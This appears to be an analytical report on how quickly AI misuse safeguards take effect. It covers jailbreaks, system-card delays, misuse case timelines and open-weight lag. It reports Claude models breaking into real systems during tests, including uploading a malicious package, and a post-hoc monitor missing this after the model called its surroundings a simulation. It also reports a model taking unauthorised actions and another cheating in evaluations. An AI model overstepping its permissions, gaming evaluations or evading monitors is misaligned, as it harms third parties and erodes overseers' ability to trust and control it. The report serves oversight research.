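OpenAI built the test from difficult material, including borderline cases, so recall on real traffic could be much higher than these percentages. It could also be lower if an attacker tries to evade the monitor. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, which gives the monitor many chances to catch it. If its misses were independent, a monitor with 80.6% recall would miss three harmful exchanges in a row less than 1% of the time. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor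 once will often do so again, and the UK institute found universal jailbreaks that kept working throughout long hacking tasks.

Interpreting recall also requires the corresponding false-alarm rate, which OpenAI doesn't give for this monitor. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and warns that they can hinder harmless users. The increase could come from catching more attackers, blocking more legitimate work, or both.

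A safeguard system can get stronger overall even when some of its layers get weaker. Without its monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Its wrongful refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. Luna, the cheapest of the three, doesn't have them, although OpenAI also rates it High in both areas.

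Safeguards can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI tested how often Astra would write a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. It completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. A criminal who took over a defender's account could therefore gain a lot without a jailbreak, although Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security.

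OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions the model takes without authorisation, but the coverage depends on which interface a customer uses. One older interface has no such monitoring because it doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. On part of a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the task.

A safeguard can have a gap that its developer doesn't know about. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice. Because of the gap, Anthropic retrospectively lowered its rating of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone compiling a table of safeguards during those months would have listed the classifiers as in place and missed the lag in what they actually covered.

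Safeguards can also become stricter or looser after launch. Fable 5's new cyber classifier blocked more requests in July, while the August revision of the model's biology protections let more through. A safeguard description written at launch therefore soon goes out of date, and a lag that ended at launch can begin again when someone finds a weakness.

### Late, missing and revised cards

Developers release some models before publishing their system cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a first model card about three weeks later. xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, but its model card is dated 20 August, 42 days later. OpenAI took 23 days to publish a card for its deep research tool, released on 2 February 2025. It never published one for GPT-4.1, released that April, saying the model wasn't a frontier model.

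xAI published Grok 4's card 42 days after releasing the model. Researchers should record this delay in disclosure separately from any delay in protection, because xAI could have had filters running from the first day. Until the card appeared, however, outsiders had no official description to test the model against. A model that never gets a card should stay in the data as a censored record.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, so a reader in December sees text from four different dates. In one revision, OpenAI expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also added results to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, 25 days after launch. OpenAI logs or dates these changes, but a researcher who wants to know what a developer disclosed on release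 day needs a copy saved that day.

The models change too. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, its index of system cards, lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum to Astra's card that covers a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A table with one release date per model will omit such updates unless each one counts as a new release.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model's abilities more easily than its claims about safeguards. The UK institute tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small businesses with weak security once it had access to the network, though real networks are larger and more complicated. This result supports OpenAI's decision to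 treat Sol as at least High. Only the institute's separate jailbreak tests addressed whether the safeguards would stop a criminal from using that ability.

METR's best-known review of 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Misalignment, unlike misuse, doesn't require a person with bad intentions. The review therefore doesn't evaluate Anthropic's misuse safeguards or provide evidence about how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks.

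METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, that conclusion might not hold for the next model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

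The terms of that review were restrictive. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, which would have left no review in the public record. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers know this only because METR disclosed it.

METR got much more access, including extensive private data, to assess how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders have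 to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has since let evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement it announced on 15 October. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), six METR staff have company hardware and workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their published analysis, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

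Embedded assessors could supply several dates missing from system cards, such as when staff first used a model, when a test first showed a dangerous ability and when a classifier first passed its test. They could also check a company's safeguards between releases. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of a whole company are much more promising for assessing misalignment than reviews of one model at its public release. The same seems true of misuse, since a classifier can have an eleven-month gap that neither starts nor ends at a launch.

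Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found a fourth, by then seven months old, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

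## How quickly real misuse is detected and stopped

Misuse reports cover what happened after release, when real users got past the safeguards described in the system card. A complete record of a case would have five dates: the first misuse, its detection, the ban on the accounts involved, a general fix that stops other people from doing the same thing, and the public report. Companies usually give only the publication date and the month of detection or of the ban. They mostly leave out the dates of the first misuse and the general fix, so outsiders can't work out how long the weakness was open.

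### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

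Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. It published its report on the campaign on Thursday 13 November, according to Fortune (2025). If detection came on 15 September, the public learned of the campaign 59 days later. There is no date for a general fix. Anthropic says it improved its classifiers for hacking, but in November it was still prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

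Anthropic also gives no date for the first misuse, which is the bigger omission. It says only that the group went unnoticed for long enough to launch its campaign, and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. In the examples it gives, Claude took 1–4 hours to go from scanning a target to gaining a foothold, and 2–6 hours to extract and sort a database. The operators spent at most half an hour on the two stages combined. At that pace, an account could have done a great deal of damage if it survived until the tenth day or ran for a week before anybody noticed.

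An earlier case took about as long to become public. In June 2025, Anthropic identified an intruder who was directing Claude step by step, and it reported the case that August.

### OpenAI's batches of bans

OpenAI groups its cases into periodic reports, which limits how long a case can wait for publication. *Scam operations* (2025), which OpenAI published on 1 October, covers fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI had disrupted them in the previous three months, so the time from ban to report was at most about 92 days. If the bans were spread evenly over that period, the average was about 46 days.

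A malware case published the same day has a similar limit, since OpenAI (2025) says its case studies came from the past quarter. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the account holders used ChatGPT to help develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

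The February 2026 report includes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help this user plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The lag for the planning request was zero because a refusal takes effect immediately. Detecting the user from paperwork that looks harmless line by line is a separate task with its own delay.

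OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The network used both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI banned the accounts, but the network may have kept its chatbot and its list of victims.

Publication dates depend heavily on the company's schedule. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and then in September 2026, so a case it stopped in December 2025 would not have appeared in one for at least eight months. Both companies say they pass information to partners before or alongside publication where they think it appropriate, which makes the delay less important. But counting cases by publication date gives little indication of when the misuse happened.

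### Campaigns that ran for weeks

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It doesn't give a timeline for each case, but scattered details put limits on several of the timelines.

| Case | Dates given | Time before it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attacking other organisations with a victim's stolen AI key | Duration only | About 3 weeks |
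| Lone activist attacking European political parties and media with stolen keys | Spring 2026 | A month |
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | Publishing by 11 September 2025; ban in December or later | At least 81 days |
| False claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025 | Ban in December or later | At least 64 days after the vote |
| Freelancers in Russia writing software for attack drones | Began in mid-May 2026; ban by the end of August | At most about 108 days |

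An AI key is a code that lets a program use a model and bills the key's owner. A thief's requests appear under the owner's name, so they are probably slower to spot. The three weeks in the top row may also have ended because the owner cancelled the key, in which case they don't measure Anthropic's speed. The same criminals once used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

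Long campaigns weren't always the most harmful. The fake news network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people read them. The activist got inside at least 14 organisations in a much shorter time. In the Moldovan case, the ban came too late to affect the election, however quickly it followed detection.

Some misuse was detected only because outsiders noticed it first, so the time to detection depended on their work. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. By contrast, Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance developer in June 2026 while the product was still in its pilot stage.

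Almost all the misuse involved older or smaller models. Anthropic found one case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That is encouraging for the stronger safeguards on Fable 5, but the model had been publicly available for only about nine weeks by the end of August. A campaign that takes a month or two to detect might not have shown up yet.

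The safeguards also moved some misuse to weaker models. A researcher in a region Anthropic doesn't serve spent several weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals before Anthropic discovered it in May 2026. Classifiers blocked such requests on the stronger models, so the thousands of messages all went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models gave mostly clerical help, which would mean the classifiers limited what the researcher gained.

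### When a banned user comes back

Another biology case shows how little a ban may settle. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have enhanced the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. (Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm, and notes that similar research can lead to vaccines.)

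Anthropic banned the accounts that month and helped take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform further under new identities and using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The lag for this case could be measured as zero, because the classifier blocked the original request immediately, or as less than a month, the time from the block to the ban. If the lag ends only when the operator loses access, it had not ended when Anthropic published its report.

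The formula for the share of time that a working jailbreak exists also applies to repeated bans. If a company takes three weeks to find each new set of accounts and the operator takes three days to replace them, the operator has access about 88% of the time. Cutting detection to three days would reduce this to 50%. Making new accounts harder to open would also reduce access, and Anthropic now asks some suspicious users to prove their identity.

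Large organisations can prepare replacement accounts in advance. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban, this time for help with videos that it apparently meant to make with other models.

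Banning a user also can't disable what they have already built. One consultant used Claude to engineer a phone surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on local AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the account did not affect it.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok complied without a jailbreak, so this was a capability release without a matching safeguard. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that people used Grok this way thousands of times an hour at the peak in early January. At 2,000 an hour, that would be 48,000 images in a day.

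Grok's developer, xAI, added restrictions in two steps.

| Date | Restriction | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | On X, only paying subscribers can create or edit images | Subscribers could continue, and the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X no longer edits photos to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Public posts fell sharply, but the chatbot still produced sexualised images |
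| 14 January | Location-based blocks where such images are illegal | Hard to check, because xAI didn't list the places |

On the day of the first restriction, the app still made pictures without a subscription, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted. Paying users had card details on file, which in theory made them easier to identify, but Fortune (2026) reported that experts, regulators and victims did not consider this a solution.

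The Associated Press tested the second set of restrictions the morning after xAI announced them. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that free users could still reach the editing tool through a button on X and in the separate app. A free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis. This shows that xAI hadn't closed the tool to free users, despite its announcement. It is weaker evidence about the ban on undressing real people, because it's unclear from the report whether the bikini images showed anyone real.

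In a stronger test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok a series of prompts. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026) found that it sometimes complied even when they said that the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualized images. The lag from the first wave of images to a mostly effective restriction was therefore weeks for public posts, but the safeguard for private use of the chatbot was still failing when Reuters ran its test, up to 20 days after the announcement.

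The misuse was detected almost immediately because Grok was posting the results in public, but the fix was slow. xAI first answered press questions with "legacy media lies", and it restricted the feature only after a global outcry. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether, which stopped the misuse in those countries without waiting for a fix from xAI. In the espionage case, the ban came within days of detection, and the longest part of the delay was probably the time before detection.

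### Break-ins that nobody noticed

The four break-ins by Claude models happened during Anthropic's hacking tests, on tasks that Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had set, so they were not customer misuse. They are still useful evidence on detection because Anthropic held complete transcripts and has published more dates for them than for customer misuse.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic started searching its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

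The earliest of the three dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Once somebody looked, they found it in one day. The fourth incident happened in January and surfaced in August, after 182 to 242 days. The evidence was in Anthropic's own files and nobody had tried to hide it, but the search began only because another company had disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and they hadn't detected the intrusions either, although in one case a model had got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. PyPI, a public library of software packages, responded fastest. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package there, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had downloaded and run it.

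Customers' requests get closer attention than these test runs did. Anthropic later checked the transcripts against its current defences and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. But a newer monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI attack even with the transcript, because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and the monitor treated them as one.

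The UK AI Security Institute disclosed a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

### What databases and reporting laws record

Public incident databases often depend on press reports, so their dates can be later than the start of the misuse. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) is dated 3 February, the day the Reuters story appeared. That was 25 days after xAI's first restriction and several weeks after the images began to spread. A researcher who used that date as the start of the problem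 would get a negative time to the first fix.

New laws require developers to report some incidents to governments. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a general limit of 15 days for serious incidents with high-risk systems, and shorter limits for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it requires reports "without undue delay".

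These deadlines start only when a company knows about, or at least suspects, an incident, so a developer that overlooks a break-in for seven months could still report it on time. Anthropic told the affected organisations about the first three break-ins three days after finding them, and told the public after six days. A report to a government after three days would meet the 15-day limits and only just meet New York's 72-hour limit, but it would miss California's 24-hour limit for urgent cases.

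The California law also covers far less than the companies' own reports do. Its definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so the 2025 espionage campaign and the Grok images probably would not have qualified. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Researchers may learn how many incidents there were but are unlikely to get the sequence of dates for each.

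Short deadlines reduce accuracy. In its July report, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation, found that the models had disregarded evidence and acted recklessly, and added the fourth incident. Early notice was still useful because the victims needed to secure their systems, but a database that kept only the first version would have the wrong number of incidents and the wrong cause.

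### Cases that never appear

Undetected misuse leaves no record, like the hidden jailbreaks that bias half-life estimates. Statisticians call this problem truncation, and it can make a trend appear in the data when there isn't one.

Suppose ten misuse campaigns begin on 1 January, and a company detects five after 10 days and the other five after 200. Its June report lists the first five, with an average detection time of 10 days. Its December report lists the rest, with an average of 200 days. Detection seems to have become twenty times slower, although all the campaigns started on the same day and the company's methods never changed. The true average of 105 days could not be calculated in June because five campaigns were still undetected.

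Companies also choose which of their detected cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it had found, not typical misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from all such bans because there was enough detail to analyse the attackers' techniques. Accounts it banned within minutes would leave little to analyse, so the sample probably leans towards longer campaigns. OpenAI had reported just over 40 networks by October 2025, after about 20 months of publishing, but a network can contain any number of accounts.

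Careless users are probably overrepresented in the published cases as well. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit internal status reports, and the Russian-speaking criminals posted their work on Telegram. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed their own security precautions. In biology, Anthropic likewise regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user. People who conceal their purpose well may take much longer to detect, and the published cases can't show how much longer.

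No single company sees a whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The first misuse a company can date may therefore come months after the campaign began on another company's model, and a ban may only push the attackers to a competitor.

A second search, like the one that found Anthropic's fourth break-in, gives at least a rough idea of how much the first one missed. Repeating such searches on a fixed sample of old customer traffic, with better tools each time, would show how many cases the original monitoring missed and how long each one lasted.

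## How much time restricted models buy before open-weight models catch up

A criminal who loses access to Claude or ChatGPT can switch to an open-weight model, which has no accounts to ban. Even if nobody breaks a hosted model's safeguards, they can therefore keep an ability from criminals only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

### A comparable model without the safeguards

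An open-weight model seems to have caught up with Claude Mythos Preview within six months. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can, like Mythos Preview, build complete attacks on software without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the analysis, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. An attacker has to pay this only once and can then share the altered copy.

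Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but government testers have had similar results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. The Decoder reports that another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, helped with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance when AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it together.

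Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a programme that gave access only to selected security partners, but by 29 September anyone could download the weights. Anthropic's partners had received Mythos Preview on 7 April, so their head start lasted between 116 and 175 days.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates measure the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that matches its score on some test, and the result depends on which test is used.

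| Published | Test | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| December 2025, AISI | Index of eight general benchmarks | 4 months |
| December 2025, AISI | Length of task a model can complete | At most 8 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
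| July 2026, AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| December 2026, Raschka | Overall model scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| December 2026, AISI | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

AISI's two figures from December 2025 use outside data. The 4-month figure comes from an index by the company Artificial Analysis that covers maths, coding, reasoning and languages. The 8-month figure comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete half of the time. AISI suggests the figures may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

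*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's own tests, in which each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also gave models ten runs at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

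AISI's headline range of 4–7 months comes from those two results. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6–10 months, but AISI hasn't published the results for individual models. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. On the same network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was already seven months old and hadn't led the field even when new, so its lag there was longer than seven months, by an unknown amount.

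The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, and its dated list, *Open-weight models*, gives general lag estimates of 3 and 4 months. For hacking alone, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood 6–7 months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days until open models reached earlier top scores. Its "typical" lag is 93 or 177 days depending on which open models are included, and an attacker can choose the best one.

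AISI's latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in October and its weights followed in November, so the lag to the release of the weights was between 145 and 174 days.

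Some methods also repeat the mistake of dropping unfinished records. *How far behind are open models?* divides most benchmarks into score levels five percentage points apart and measures how long after the first closed model an open model reached each level. It leaves out levels that no open model has reached yet. These censored cases probably include some of the longest lags, so the average is likely to be too short.

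### Why equal scores may not mean equal usefulness

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which mostly tests whether a model can find known flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was about two months old, so the lag behind it on this benchmark was at most 66 days. GLM-5.3 was still behind both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. An attacker needs both abilities, so the CyberGym lag alone would be misleading.

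Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview was closer. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. These results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 can do something its predecessor couldn't, but because the numbers are small, they are weaker evidence that it is as reliable as Mythos Preview.

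Some correct answers may also come from cheating. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in a separate evaluation. A cheat that works in a test may be useless against a real company. Closed models have the same problem, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

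An open model can also be more useful to an attacker than a closed model with the same score. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run, but extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes get past the steps where it usually stalls. AISI also made little effort to tune the open models for performance, while a criminal group could spend months adapting one to its own work.

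Hardware may limit small groups more than large ones. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. An attacker or defender who wants to run everything at home could therefore face a lag several months longer than one who can rent a data centre.

### Which actors does withholding delay?

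Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates three quantities that people often call by the same name. The release lag, which AISI and Epoch AI measure, is the time between two models' release dates. Substitution time is how long a particular actor needs to get an adequate alternative by any route. A spy agency might steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary long before a comparable open model appears. The third quantity is the time until somebody has carried out an attack or installed a protection.

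A model's weights can be released long before defenders benefit from them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it opened hosted access. A national laboratory could probably have used them that week, while a small hospital may never be able to. Even a hospital that can run the model isn't safer until it has found and fixed the weaknesses in its own systems.

Commey's model compares four policies: keeping an AI model restricted, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights at once with default safeguards, and publishing them at once with almost no safeguards. While the AI model is restricted, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for substitutes. Each group has its own constant hazard rate, λ, of finding one, so its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

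In the baseline case, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute for the restricted model, and defenders take 1.43. After one year of restriction, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute, so the restriction would have slowed both groups but left attackers ahead. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it at the start would help defenders more at the one-year point, because more of them would otherwise still lack a substitute.

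Developers may still have good reasons to withhold the weights. Careless or unskilled attackers may have no other way to get the ability, so publication gives them almost all of it. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Default safeguards may be worth including even in published models, because they can discourage people who won't bother to remove them.

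Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. Commey warns against reading these percentages as probabilities. They depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent restriction came out best 7.7% of the time with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one.

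Restricting models can hinder defenders, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the hosted models they tried refused because the material contained real attack commands. The responders finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face still recommends keeping safeguards on hosted models, but it wants responders to have a vetted model of their own in reserve.

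### The chance of a useful head start

For a head start to work, selected defenders must finish installing protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. In Commey's model, the probability of this is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders install protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The table applies the formula to lags like those AISI has measured, treating the arrival of a comparable open model as the end of the head start. It uses Commey's baseline of 0.95 a year for λ. That rate already allows for rival releases, so the results are somewhat too low.

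| Head start | Defenders need 5 months on average | Defenders need 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 48% | 13% |
| 7 months | 61% | 20% |
| 10 months | 67% | 24% |

Speeding up the defenders helps much more than extending the head start from four months to ten. A slow defender with ten months has half the chance of succeeding that a fast one has with four. A developer that wants restricted access to help should therefore care at least as much about how quickly its partners can repair software as about how long it withholds the model.

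The rates are guesses. Commey lists six things nobody has measured: how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long ordinary defenders take to find one, how long defenders take to turn access into installed protection, how many attackers could act only because of a public release, how much extra defensive work wider access would produce, and how often and for how long hosted safeguards block legitimate defenders. None of these numbers can be worked out from the published release lags.

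### Do defenders use the adaptation buffer?

AISI describes the open-weight lag as "preparation time" for defenders, which is close to an adaptation buffer. The reasoning comes from older practices, such as the coordinated disclosure of software flaws and the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI published the largest version 264 days after announcing the model.

Critics question who benefits from the time. Commey points out that restricted access also protects a developer's revenue, whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that without records showing repairs were installed, a head start may be only privileged access. The head start also begins on different days for different defenders. Partners had Mythos Preview from 7 April, but a company outside the programme had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5. That company's head start over users of GLM-5.3 was between 53 and 112 days, and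 Fable 5 was offline for 19 of them.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for those partners, is the best available test of whether defenders use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that it led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws while the model was still restricted, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. A well-staffed vendor that controls its own updates can evidently find and fix many flaws in a short head start.

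Finding a flaw helps only once the maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. The figure of 10,000 counts flaws found, not how many were fixed or how long the fixes took. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted reports of flaws and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and prioritising reports, but that the announcement included no repair times.

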